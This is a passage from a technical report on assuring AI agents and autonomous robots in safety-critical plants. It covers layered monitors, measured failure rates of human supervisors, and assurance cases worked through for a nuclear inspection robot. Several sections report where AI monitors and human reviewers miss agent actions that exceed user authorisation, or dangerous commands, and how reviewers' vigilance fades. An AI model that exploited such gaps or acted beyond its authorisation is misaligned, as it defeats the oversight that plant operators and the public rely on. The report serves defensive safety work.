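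Each layer checks something different, so the system is safe only if all three succeed. Adding a layer therefore does not multiply reliability as an independent backup does. If each layer fails on 1 in 1,000 missions, at least one could fail on as many as 3 in 1,000. To keep the total below 1 in 100,000, with the risk split equally, each layer would have to fail on fewer than 1 in 300,000 missions. Demonstrating that by testing would take about 900,000 missions per layer without a failure.

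Shared faults also have a different effect here. Layers that use the same language model may all fail on the same mission, but three failures on one mission ruin fewer missions than three failures on different ones. Bensalem and colleagues therefore say that correlation makes their simplest bound too pessimistic but still valid. The shared-fault calculation still applies when an operator wants one layer to catch what another has missed. In that case, replacing one of the language models with a competitor's may only partly reduce shared faults, because leading models share much of their training data.

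The first layer may be the hardest to build, because ordinary instructions are difficult to turn into rules that a program can check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for a check that instead uses a language model to review the actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, before they run. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from under 10% to about 30%. At 17%, if an agent made a dangerous request in 1 of 100 missions, one would get through about once in 590 missions. This may be a large improvement for a programmer who had no check, but it is far from what a safety function needs.

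*GURU* describes an arrangement that depends less on such judgements. Learned agents make proposals, validated conventional tools do the critical calculations, and a rules engine decides between them. This works best where engineers already have a trusted way to calculate the answer, such as a spacecraft's path.

### When there is no obvious safe state

An agent that plans maintenance has no equivalent of a vehicle's brakes. The monitor could reject its new schedule and return to the last one an engineer approved, which is probably safe for a week or two. But if a bearing is wearing faster than expected, the old schedule gradually becomes dangerous too. The old schedule therefore needs an expiry date, and someone has to be available to replace it. An aircraft in flight and a ventilator keeping a patient alive pose a similar problem over much shorter periods, because the fallback has to keep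 doing a demanding job.

Some maintenance limits are easy to program, such as never scheduling work on both backup pumps at once or never postponing an inspection past its legal deadline. It is much harder to write a rule for whether the plant as a whole is getting enough maintenance. The harm from a bad decision may also appear months later as an increase in unplanned shutdowns, so a monitor that tracks shutdowns would detect it too late.

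A better monitor can't make up for missing information either. Suppose a good bearing and a worn one look identical in the plant's records, and postponing the inspection is safe only for the good one. Wan and colleagues prove that no monitor using only these records can be both safe and useful. A monitor that wrongly allows postponement for at most 1 in 1,000 worn bearings must also refuse it for at least 999 in 1,000 good ones. To do better, the operator needs new evidence, such as a vibration measurement.

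The operator could let the agent add or reorder jobs and require an engineer's approval before it removes or delays any. If a planning agent's mistakes could disable protection equipment, it may be better to let it only give advice. Joint guidance from the NCSC and its international partners, which New Business summarises, recommends starting small and using agents only for low-risk tasks.

### What human supervisors catch

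When engineers cannot write down a limit, they usually ask a person to approve the agent's work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. But human supervisors also fail, and an operator who counts supervision as a protective measure needs to know their failure rate.

Some reasons to expect problems with human supervision predate AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation removes the practice people need to step in when it fails. It also discusses automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and the complacency that the nuclear regulators also expect in some operators. It is a position paper that reviews other research, so it contains no estimate of how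 often supervisors of agents miss something.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which 36 people each worked on six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it contained a silent defect that passed the check. The researchers had warned all participants that the check covered only basic functions, but they resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

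Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Time was a better sign of careful checking than confidence, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, and just 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These last numbers are small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

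A much larger experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), found even lower detection. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which the agent asked permission to run commands. At one point, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

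Anthropic was justifying a product change, and the testers were not risking their own code, so plant operators might do considerably better. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. But a person may be a weak backup to an automatic check. The check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those (5%), compared with 15% of the ones the check blocked. The commands that were hard for the software seem to have been hard for people too, so even these two very different safeguards did not fail independently.

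Field data show a similar drift over months, though its cause is less certain. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who made 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period. The reviewers may have become careless, or the agents may have improved. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation but had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not rule out the second.

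The form of the request also affects what a supervisor can do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without its effect on the files. In a plant, that omission would be like asking an operator to approve "run procedure 14" without listing the valves it moves. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends showing the surrounding software's own warning before the agent's explanation, and never answering a request automatically. Four of the five agent tools it tested wait indefinitely for an answer. That is reasonable before a job starts, but an agent that waits halfway through one needs a safe state to wait in.

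### Testing the supervisors

None of these experiments measured how long a person needs to take physical control, which matters more than careful review when a plant is changing quickly. Suppose a tank will overflow 90 seconds after an alarm and its inlet valve takes 20 seconds to close. The supervisor has 70 seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and act. If the median response takes 30 seconds but 1 in 20 takes longer than 70, the supervisor will be too late 5% of the time. A trial should therefore report the slowest responses as well as the average, and time each response until the plant is safe, not just until the person touches the controls.

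The participants should be the people who will do the job, using the real displays, at the end of a shift as well as the beginning. The trial should record:

- the share of each type of fault that they catch, especially plausible errors with no alarm
- the time they take to detect the fault and make the plant safe
- how often they stop the agent when nothing is wrong
- how these results change over a shift and over several months
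- whether their confidence has any relation to their performance

Faults in the trial have to be rare, or people will watch more closely than they do at work. Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that even one visible failure can distort the next case. Suppose 1 job in 200 contains an inserted fault, and 20 operators each review 15 jobs a day. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1 in 10 faults, they would have to catch about 30 in a row, which takes 20 working days. If they missed one, the trial would need 46 faults. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 100 would take about 200 working days without a miss, and below 1 in 1,000, a modest target for a protection system, about eight years. Even then, the result would be an average for the group and could hide one operator who misses half the faults.

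A trial should also include the faults that defeat the automatic monitor, because those are left to the supervisor. In the invented example with the sensor fault, that fault causes about 91% of the unsafe moves that get past the monitor. If the supervisor sees only a map drawn from the same sensor, and catches none of those moves but half of the others, the rate improves from 1 in 9,000 missions to about 1 in 9,500. If a separate camera let the supervisor catch half of all the unsafe moves that get past the monitor, the rate would be about 1 in 18,000.

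## How does an assurance case connect evidence to a claim of safety?

The evidence for the inspection robot might include a proof about its safety agent, a stopping trial and a test of its supervisors, but none of these directly shows that the robot is safe to use in the store. An assurance case states that claim and sets out each step of reasoning from the evidence to it, so that other people can look for a step that fails. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

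### The parts and the two notations

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot stops before it touches a container". Evidence is a record that someone can check, such as a trial report. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to support the claim. Context defines what the claim is about, including which robot, which room and what counts as safe.

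An assumption is a claim that the case relies on but does not support. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their warmth. The camera's supplier has to assume that clothing does not hide the warmth, so the company using the camera may have to restrict what its workers wear.

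Engineers often draw the case as a diagram. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. Of these, 17 had used a structured notation and 13 had used ordinary written reports. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), and they cover much the same ground:

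| Part | Example | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The robot stops before it touches a container | Goal | Claim |
| Reasoning | Deal with each hazard separately | Strategy | Argument |
| Evidence | Report of the stopping trial | Solution | Evidence |
| Context | One mapped room | Context | Wording of the claim, or a note |
| Assumption | The map is up to date | Assumption | Claim without support |
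| Why a step is valid | The list of hazards is complete | Justification | Side claim |

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) added ways to show objections in the diagram and mark where a reader needs more grounds for confidence. Neither notation makes a weak argument stronger, and one of the practitioners complained that such details distract people from the premises and reasoning.

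### A case for the inspection robot

Anderson and Dennis published a safety case for an imaginary robot that surveys a nuclear storage pond. Its top claim is that the robot is adequately safe. The claims below that cover the choice of a robot over other options, the hazards, the safety requirements, the design, the site's safety management and compliance with standards. Several parts are placeholders because the documents do not exist for an imaginary robot.

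The case below is for a robot like the one at Manchester and is much shorter than a nuclear operator's would be. The figures are invented, except for a radiation dose of 2 millisieverts (mSv), a unit that measures the health risk from radiation. Anderson and Dennis put the consequence of a collision in the pond at less than 2 mSv.

- Top claim: the robot is acceptably safe for one photographic inspection of the store each week.
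- Operating domain: one mapped room with a level, dry floor and nobody inside. The dose rate is below a set limit, and the robot moves at no more than 0.1 metres per second.
- Risk criterion: the chance that using the robot causes a release from a container, or a dose above 2 mSv to anyone, is below 1 in 10,000 a year. No further reduction is reasonably practicable.
- Assumptions: the map is current, and the dose rate stays stable during a mission.

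The site operator makes this claim. Adler and Klaes point out that a manufacturer can claim acceptable safety only for the intended use, and a component supplier only for properties of its component. The manufacturer's case for the robot could support part of the operator's case but could not replace it.

The argument splits the top claim by hazard and gives each hazard a share of the permitted risk.

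| Hazard | Highest chance of harm a year | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 2 in 100,000 | The robot rarely hits a container, and a collision seldom topples or breaches one | Stopping trial; proof about the safety agent; tests of how hard the robot can push |
| Missed defect | 4 in 100,000 | Photographs reveal nearly all dangerous defects before they cause a release | Trial with realistic defects; survey of what the camera can see; check for missing photographs |
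| Stranded robot | 4 in 100,000 | The robot seldom gets stuck, and staff can retrieve it without a high dose | Endurance runs; battery measurements; retrieval drills; dose survey |

The shares add up to 10 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000. The split is valid only if these are all the hazards that matter, so the operator also needs a hazard analysis to support that side claim. A separate branch has to cover ALARP, including the choice of this robot over the alternatives.

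For missed defects, suppose one container in the store develops a dangerous defect every century. The inspections must then miss no more than 4 in 1,000 such defects. If reviewers find all 29 realistic defects in a trial set of photographs, the operator can claim a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Four independent inspections at that rate would miss 1 defect in 10,000. But the inspections are not independent for a crack that faces the wall, because it will be missing from the photographs every week. This branch therefore depends more on the camera survey than on the detection rate.

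Suppose the robot gets stuck once in ten years, a recovery vehicle fails to pull it out 1 time in 50, and a person who goes in receives more than 2 mSv 1 time in 50. Multiplying these gives a 4 in 100,000 chance each year that someone receives more than 2 mSv. At 50 missions a year, getting stuck once in ten years means once in 500 missions, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 missions without a stranding. That is 30 years of inspections, so the developer would have to do most of them in a laboratory. Showing the recovery vehicle's failure rate with the same confidence would take about 150 drills without a failure. Support for the 1 in 50 chance of exceeding 2 mSv would come mainly from the dose survey, a time limit and a personal alarm, because nobody would send people in repeatedly to measure it.

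### What the stopping trial supports

The collision branch seems to have the best evidence. The developer has run the 30,000 failure-free approaches needed to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The operator expects the safety agent to have to stop the robot about twice a mission, or 100 times a year. The main danger is that the robot keeps pushing against a stack after it touches it, and push tests suggest that at most 1 collision in 1,000 would topple or breach a container. The chance of harm is therefore

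100 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100,000 a year

This is half the permitted amount, so an assessor might be inclined to accept the branch and move on.

The operator, however, claims that the robot stops before it touches anything in the store. The developer's report directly supports only the narrower claim that, on a clean laboratory floor, the safety agent registered a stop in time when the robot approached a cone, barrel or box tall enough to cross the LiDAR's beam. Each difference between these two claims is a possible gap in the argument.

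### Adding the doubts and dealing with them

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the claim might not follow even if the evidence is correct. The stopping trial has at least five defeaters, which require different responses.

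The trial's log may be wrong, because it counted a stop whenever the safety agent registered one, even though the robot might have touched the obstacle first. This possibility undermines the evidence. A ceiling camera filmed every approach, but finding no contact in a random sample of 3,000 clips would show only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches involved contact. The full set could still include up to about 30 collisions. The developer therefore has to check all 30,000 clips, which takes 83 hours at ten seconds each. It finds no contact, which resolves this doubt.

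The laboratory obstacles may be easier to detect than the ones in the store. If the LiDAR scans a single horizontal plane, it will miss a shelf edge above that plane. This is an undercutting defeater, because the trial can be accurate and still provide no evidence about shelves, and more trials with cones would not help. Suppose a store survey shows that 5 of the 100 stops a year would involve objects the beam misses. The robot would hit all five, and the chance of harm from those alone would be 5 in 1,000 a year, 250 times the permitted chance.

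The operator could solve this with a method that Anderson and Dennis propose for the pond robot. They surround it with flexible "cat's whiskers" that press switches on contact and cut power to the propellers. A wheeled robot would also need a brake that closes when the power goes off. The whiskers are crude, but their simplicity makes it easier to justify a reliability figure. Anderson and Dennis warn that frequent activation could wear out the parts or encourage operators to disable them, which should not be a problem at about five activations a year. If the whiskers work in 3,000 trials without a failure, the operator can claim that they fail less than once in 1,000 times. The expected number of collisions is then

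95 × 1/10,000 + 5 × 1/1,000 = 0.0145 a year

and the chance of harm is about 1.45 in 100,000 a year, which is within the limit.

The LiDAR may freeze and keep reporting a clear path. This is a rebutting defeater, since the robot would drive into the next obstacle. This shared fault can also make the navigation and the safety agent fail together. If a freeze happens once in ten years and lasts for the rest of a mission, the whiskers would have to stop the robot about two extra times every ten years. That adds only 0.02 in 100,000 to the annual chance of harm. The developer freezes the LiDAR signal in a trial and confirms that the whiskers still stop the robot.

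The store's floor may be more slippery than the laboratory's. At 0.1 metres per second, a robot with the reaction time and brakes from the earlier stopping calculation needs 2 cm to stop. With a quarter of the braking force it would need 3.5 cm, still less than the safety agent's threshold of 5 cm. Tests on dusty samples of the store's floor paint show at least half the laboratory's braking force, so the operator can resolve this doubt without repeating the trial.

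Finally, the estimate of 100 stops a year may be too low, and nobody can settle this before the robot starts work. The operator accepts this residual doubt and counts every stop. The chance of harm would exceed the limit at about 136 stops a year, so the operator suspends the missions if the count reaches 130 in any twelve months.

The collision branch now has a new safety device and several new pieces of evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this, since dealing with defeaters normally adds claims and evidence to a case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and how severe it could be, especially when someone dismisses the defeater. For the floor, the record would include the assumption that the paint samples represent the whole store. If the site later repaints, an engineer will know to recheck that assumption.

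### Methods that make doubt explicit

People who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, and may notice supporting evidence more readily than problems. Eliminative argumentation tries to counter this by making the search for doubts the main task. The team raises defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, answers each one, and then looks for defeaters in the answers. Its confidence in the claim grows as it removes them. For example, the ceiling camera might have a blind spot, and the developer would have to check for one.

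Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, also requires a search for defeaters but starts with a more disciplined positive argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) limits the writer to five kinds of step, and the robot's case uses all of them:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, as when "acceptably safe" becomes a chance of harm below 1 in 10,000 a year.
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as the three hazards.
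- Substitution replaces one thing with another that is equivalent for the purpose, such as a shelf with a laboratory cone.
- Calculation works out a value, such as the number of collisions a year.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a record, such as the trial report.

Each step needs a side claim explaining why the step is valid. To justify the substitution, the writer would have to claim that the LiDAR detects everything in the store at least as well as it detects the laboratory cones. Anyone who knew about the shelves could have rejected that claim before the 30,000 approaches began.

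The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning the team has considered every credible objection, or "defeater", and does not expect new information to change its conclusion. Any defeater that remains becomes a residual doubt, and someone has to decide whether the system is acceptable despite it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in that case is that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. The paper finds that Assurance 2.0 gives no threshold for acceptable residual doubt, so practitioners have to set one for each system.

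Defeaters can be useful in practice. One of Diemert and colleagues' interviewees had already produced safety cases for several releases of a product when the team first tried using defeaters. The team found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, and about 12 of them were hard to fix. That is one person's account, but 12 of the 19 interviewees had used defeaters and generally found them valuable, though they complained that there is no rule for when to stop looking. Language models can suggest more defeaters. *CoDefeater* (2024) explores this idea with cases that include a small drone's battery. However, a longer list does not show that the search is complete.

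Researchers disagree about whether resolving a defeater should leave an assessor more confident than before it was raised. Some argue that checking the 30,000 clips only restores the confidence the assessor had before anyone questioned the log. Others argue that the assessor should now be more confident, because the evidence has withstood a serious doubt. The second view seems closer to how an assessor would react in practice, provided that the doubt was serious.

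### Should confidence be a number?

Some researchers want to calculate how confident a reader should be in the top claim. One family of methods uses Bayesian networks. The analyst assigns a degree of belief to each item at the bottom of the case and numbers for how strongly each claim supports the one above, and software calculates the result. Another family uses Dempster-Shafer theory, which separates disbelief from uncertainty, so "I don't know" is different from "I think it is equally likely to be true or false". One such method needs four numbers for each item at the bottom and three for each claim above. A case with 500 items and claims in total would need between 1,500 and 2,000 numbers.

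The collision branch shows why people disagree about this. It depends on two reliability tests, each with 95% confidence, so the operator can be at least 90% confident that both limits hold. It also depends on the shelf survey, the push tests, the floor samples and the footage. If the analyst assigns 95% confidence to each of those four as well, and treats all six as independent, the combined confidence is 74%. Splitting the survey into two parts, each with 95% confidence, lowers it to 70%, even though the robot hasn't changed.

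The 95% for the stopping trial comes from counting approaches, but the 95% for the survey would be someone's impression. Multiplying them makes them look equally reliable. The result is also hard to use, because nobody has established whether 74% is enough to approve a robot.

Of the 19 people Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative opinion of such methods, and only two had used one on a real system. Some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers might trust it. Others expected trouble explaining the number to a regulator. The one clear supporter found that experts give better judgements when they can correct a proposed figure than when they have to produce one. The researchers recruited interviewees from their own professional contacts, so the proportions may not apply more widely.

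Another objection is technical. Diemert and colleagues describe work by Graydon and Holloway, who tried to reproduce the published examples for several methods. They mostly failed or found the results implausible, and concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to justify a critical system.

Supporters of eliminative argumentation have proposed a simpler measure, the number of resolved defeaters out of the total. The collision branch would score 4 out of 5. But the count gives equal weight to a frozen LiDAR and a spelling mistake in the log, so a developer could raise the score to 24 out of 25 by adding and resolving 20 trivial defeaters.

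In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge a case by whether its logic is sound, how probable its claims are, how well it has withstood objections, and what risks remain, rather than by any single measure. This seems the most sensible approach for a safety-critical user, because an assessor can check a failure rate against the trial that produced it, while an overall confidence score may hide which part of the case is weakest.

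### Templates for autonomous systems

Templates save developers from starting with a blank page and can remind them of branches they have forgotten. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, guides developers through a safety case for a single learned component. The inspection robot's developers might use it for a classifier that looks for corrosion in photographs. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, explain why such a component needs careful evidence about its data. A system that classified skin lesions beat clinicians on images similar to its training data but was much less accurate on others. Even with a good case for the robot's classifier, the operator would still have to show that the camera photographs every container and that someone acts on the results.

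For the whole system, York offers *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), updated in July 2026. It has eight stages, from defining the operating context to verifying the finished system, and a reusable argument for each. The top claim splits into one claim about safety inside the operating context and another about safety outside it.

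By this split, the robot's case above is incomplete, because it covers only missions that stay within the operating domain. Under SACE, the developer would also have to show that the robot recognises when it has left its domain, for example because of a radiation leak, that it has a strategy for minimising the risk, and that the strategy works. Driving straight out might be better than halting, but it could spread contamination through the door.

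Hawkins and colleagues take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, so the user has to supply the risk criterion. SACE covers one autonomous system at a time, before deployment. Other processes cover safety management during operation, and other guidance covers legal and ethical questions. The user also has to understand the workplace. Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 research projects on assuring autonomy and found that only one, on AI for ambulance calls, had applied a method for studying the wider system of people, tasks and equipment.

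Adelard's templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl use CAE and cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, learned sensors and changes to the system. They mainly add a set of likely defeaters for each area. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the templates as scaffolding and expect users to do more than fill in the details. The templates often omit side claims to keep the diagrams short, and Bloomfield and colleagues tell users to write and justify these claims in a real case. A user who skips that work could easily repeat the mistake with the cones and shelves.

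Reference cases are more specific. *Towards Patterns for a Reference Assurance Case for Autonomous Inspection Robots* (2025) proposes reusable arguments based on common kinds of mission, with evidence from formal verification, simulation and physical experiments. Its first example is a robot that inspects road verges. A nuclear operator could reuse the argument that the robot visits every inspection point but would have to add the radiation hazards. This work is at an early stage. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built a related tool that regenerates the argument for a nuclear inspection robot when a specification or verification result changes, but an engineer still has to decide whether the new result is good enough.

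These templates mostly suit systems with a stated job and identifiable components. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses generative models and agents, whose capabilities developers often discover only after training. It classifies the claims, arguments and evidence that a safety case might use, and provides patterns for systems that keep changing or have no agreed right answers to test against.

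One assurance-case pattern compares the AI with whatever it would replace. For example, a power station could claim that a language-model agent overlooks urgent repairs no more often than its current planners do. The station would not need to define a perfect maintenance plan, but it would need to know how often its planners overlook urgent repairs and whether that rate is acceptable. The comparison could also hide a new kind of mistake if the overall rates are similar. Lee and colleagues' own case study is a system that evaluates bids for government contracts, so a plant operator would have to identify the physical hazards and the protections against them.

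### One case for an assessor, an operator and the public

Under the Safety-Critical Systems Club's standard, the argument should be understandable to everyone with a stake in the case, but most readers could not follow a complete diagram with hundreds of boxes. The duty holder can prepare shorter versions for different readers, such as assessors, operators and members of the public, provided that each statement comes from the full case and keeps any condition that affects its meaning.

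| Reader | How the collision branch could appear |
|---|---|
| Assessor | Within the stated operating domain, the chance that a collision topples or breaches a container is below 2 in 100,000 a year. The full argument, test data, resolved defeaters and residual doubt are attached. |
| Operator | Start only when the room is empty, the floor is dry and the whiskers have passed their check. Record every safety stop. Suspend missions if there are 130 stops in any twelve months. |
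| Public | The robot moves slowly and only when nobody is in the room. A separate contact device stops it if its main sensor misses something. A damaging collision is very unlikely but possible, and the site will suspend the robot if it needs to make more safety stops than expected. |

The operator's version is a set of instructions taken directly from the case. The dry-floor requirement comes from the operating domain, and the limit of 130 stops comes from the residual doubt. If the duty holder relaxed either one to make the work easier, that would change the case, and the assessor would need to know.

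The public version omits the calculations and could also leave out security details or a supplier's confidential data, as long as it notes these omissions. It should not state that the robot "cannot damage a container", because that claim is not in the full case. Even an accurate figure can mislead. A chance of 2 in 100,000 a year averages out to once in 50,000 years, which a reader may take to mean that nothing will happen for 50,000 years. The duty holder could explain that the estimate applies to every year, including the first.

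Some of Diemert and colleagues' interviewees worried that leaving resolved defeaters in the final case would invite unfair criticism from readers who do not know the method. That may be a reason to leave most of them out of a public leaflet. The assessor should still see them all, because without them the assessor cannot tell which doubts the developer failed to consider. Operators may need some of them too. A technician who knows that the whiskers are there because the LiDAR misses the shelves is less likely to remove them when they get in the way.

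## Do assurance cases lead to better safety decisions?

The inspection robot's assurance case improved when someone asked whether the LiDAR could detect the shelves. The method doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask such questions, and critics object that starting from the claim that a system is safe leads authors to overlook danger.

### Leveson's objection

The best-known critic of assurance cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. Her main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and discount evidence against it. A team asked how the robot could damage a container would probably look at the shelves sooner than a team asked to show that the robot is safe.

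Leveson (2014) would rather have regulators prescribe the safety work. On the System Safety mailing list, she argued that a company following a required process cannot choose what it tells the regulator or leave out negative evidence. She also doubted that American regulators could find enough people able to evaluate whatever argument a company submitted. In her experience, some of the companies promoting safety cases in the United States hoped to escape the procedural standards they already had to follow.

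Leveson gave the example of a goal-based standard for air traffic control, which experts on both sides of the Atlantic had vetted. She called the supporting analysis dangerously incomplete. Her project easily found important cases that the analysis had missed, and she thought the probabilities were invented, particularly those for human behaviour. She argued that review does not solve this problem when the methods of analysis are inadequate. She preferred the approach of MIL-STD-882, an American military standard that requires hazard analysis and other specific tasks, although she accepted that it was imperfect.

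Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway, replied that confirmation bias affects every kind of regulation because the developer always supplies the evidence. A developer can produce polished records of a required review that found nothing useful. In his project, the rail authority prescribed both the engineering process and the safety case, so regulators can combine the two approaches.

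Aviation supports part of each argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify a system against its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements, as in the two Boeing 737 crashes where the design did not handle a fault in a single sensor. Prescribed work therefore seems good at checking known requirements but less good at finding missing ones. Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, also regard flawed requirements as the largest contributor to software-related accidents, and argue that engineers must design safety in from the start because a later argument cannot make a system safe.

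Leveson's alternative is harder to apply to learned agents, because regulators have no settled development process to prescribe for them. But her warning about setting goals without methods to check them still applies fully.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The British government commissioned the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

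Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That assumption turned writing the safety case into a paperwork exercise. The flying record was weak evidence of safety. Even if the fleet had gone 30 years without a fire of this kind, that would show with 95% confidence only that such fires happened less than about once every ten years. The record would also be a poor guide to the safety of an ageing aircraft, because its condition changes over time.

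In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the military's safety case system had created a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The faults he listed included excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing to industry and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. A plant operator that asks an agent's supplier to write the whole safety case could easily repeat the last two faults.

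Haddon-Cave did not recommend abolishing safety cases after the loss of Nimrod XV230, although the accident is often cited as evidence against them. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes a passage in which he wrote that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks, and that the loss would have been avoided. He wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would start from the dangers. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the military aviation regulator set up after the review.

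His conclusion that a careful case would have prevented the accident is a judgement, though a well-informed one. The critics still have a point, because the Nimrod case was worse than no case in that it led people to believe someone had already looked for the danger.

### How supporters would counter the bias

Supporters of safety cases generally accept that confirmation bias is a problem. To counter it, they propose independent review, an explicit search for defeaters, and an early start. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Assurance Case Guidance* has a chapter on avoiding this bias.

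*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* argues that Leveson pays too little attention to the regulator. Wilkinson helped develop the safety case systems for offshore oil and gas in Britain and Australia, so he is defending his own work, but he also knows how the regulators operate. He writes that both systems emphasise rigorous challenge by the regulator to counter confirmation bias. He adds that regulators in those countries seemed to have somewhat higher status and pay than those in the United States, at least in the past.

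The Nimrod safety case failed even though it had an independent adviser, so independence alone is not enough. A reviewer also needs enough time and knowledge of the system, and the power to refuse approval. An independent reviewer who knows nuclear protection systems well but has never examined a language-model agent may miss the agent's main weaknesses.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want developers to guard against the bias by looking for defeaters while they build the case. Stålhane and Myklebust (2023), in *The many faces of safety cases*, suggest a "negative safety case" that starts with "The system is unsafe if…". For the inspection robot, that sentence could end with "an obstacle is above the LiDAR's beam" or "the robot stops beside a strong source and nobody can retrieve it". This takes little effort to try and changes what the author has to look for. But a team under pressure might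 list only the objections it knows how to answer, so someone who gains nothing from approval should contribute to the list.

Starting an assurance case early leaves time for its findings to change the design. The Nimrod team wrote its case for an aircraft that had been in service for decades, when any serious finding would have been expensive and unwelcome. A plant operator that buys a finished agent is in a similar position with the agent itself, but it controls the permissions, monitors and protection equipment around the agent and can start the case for those early.

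### What companies use safety cases for

Stålhane and Myklebust interviewed 35 risk experts from 17 companies and organisations, 13 of them in Norway and Sweden. Most of the experts had written or assessed safety cases. None of the companies developed AI systems.

| What the companies said | Companies, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Work on the case should start as early as possible | 13 |
| The case helps communication | 13 |
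| The purpose is to show compliance with standards and regulations | 10 |
| They keep records linking the product to the case | 8 |
| They develop the case continuously alongside the product | 3 |
| A safety case proves nothing and only describes how they worked | 1 |

The most revealing result is probably that 13 companies wanted to start the case early but only three worked on it continuously. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) rejects the criticism that developers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project. That is fair as a description of the method, and the interviews do not show that the other 14 companies left everything to the end. But they do suggest that few companies work on the case continuously, which the best defence of safety cases depends on.

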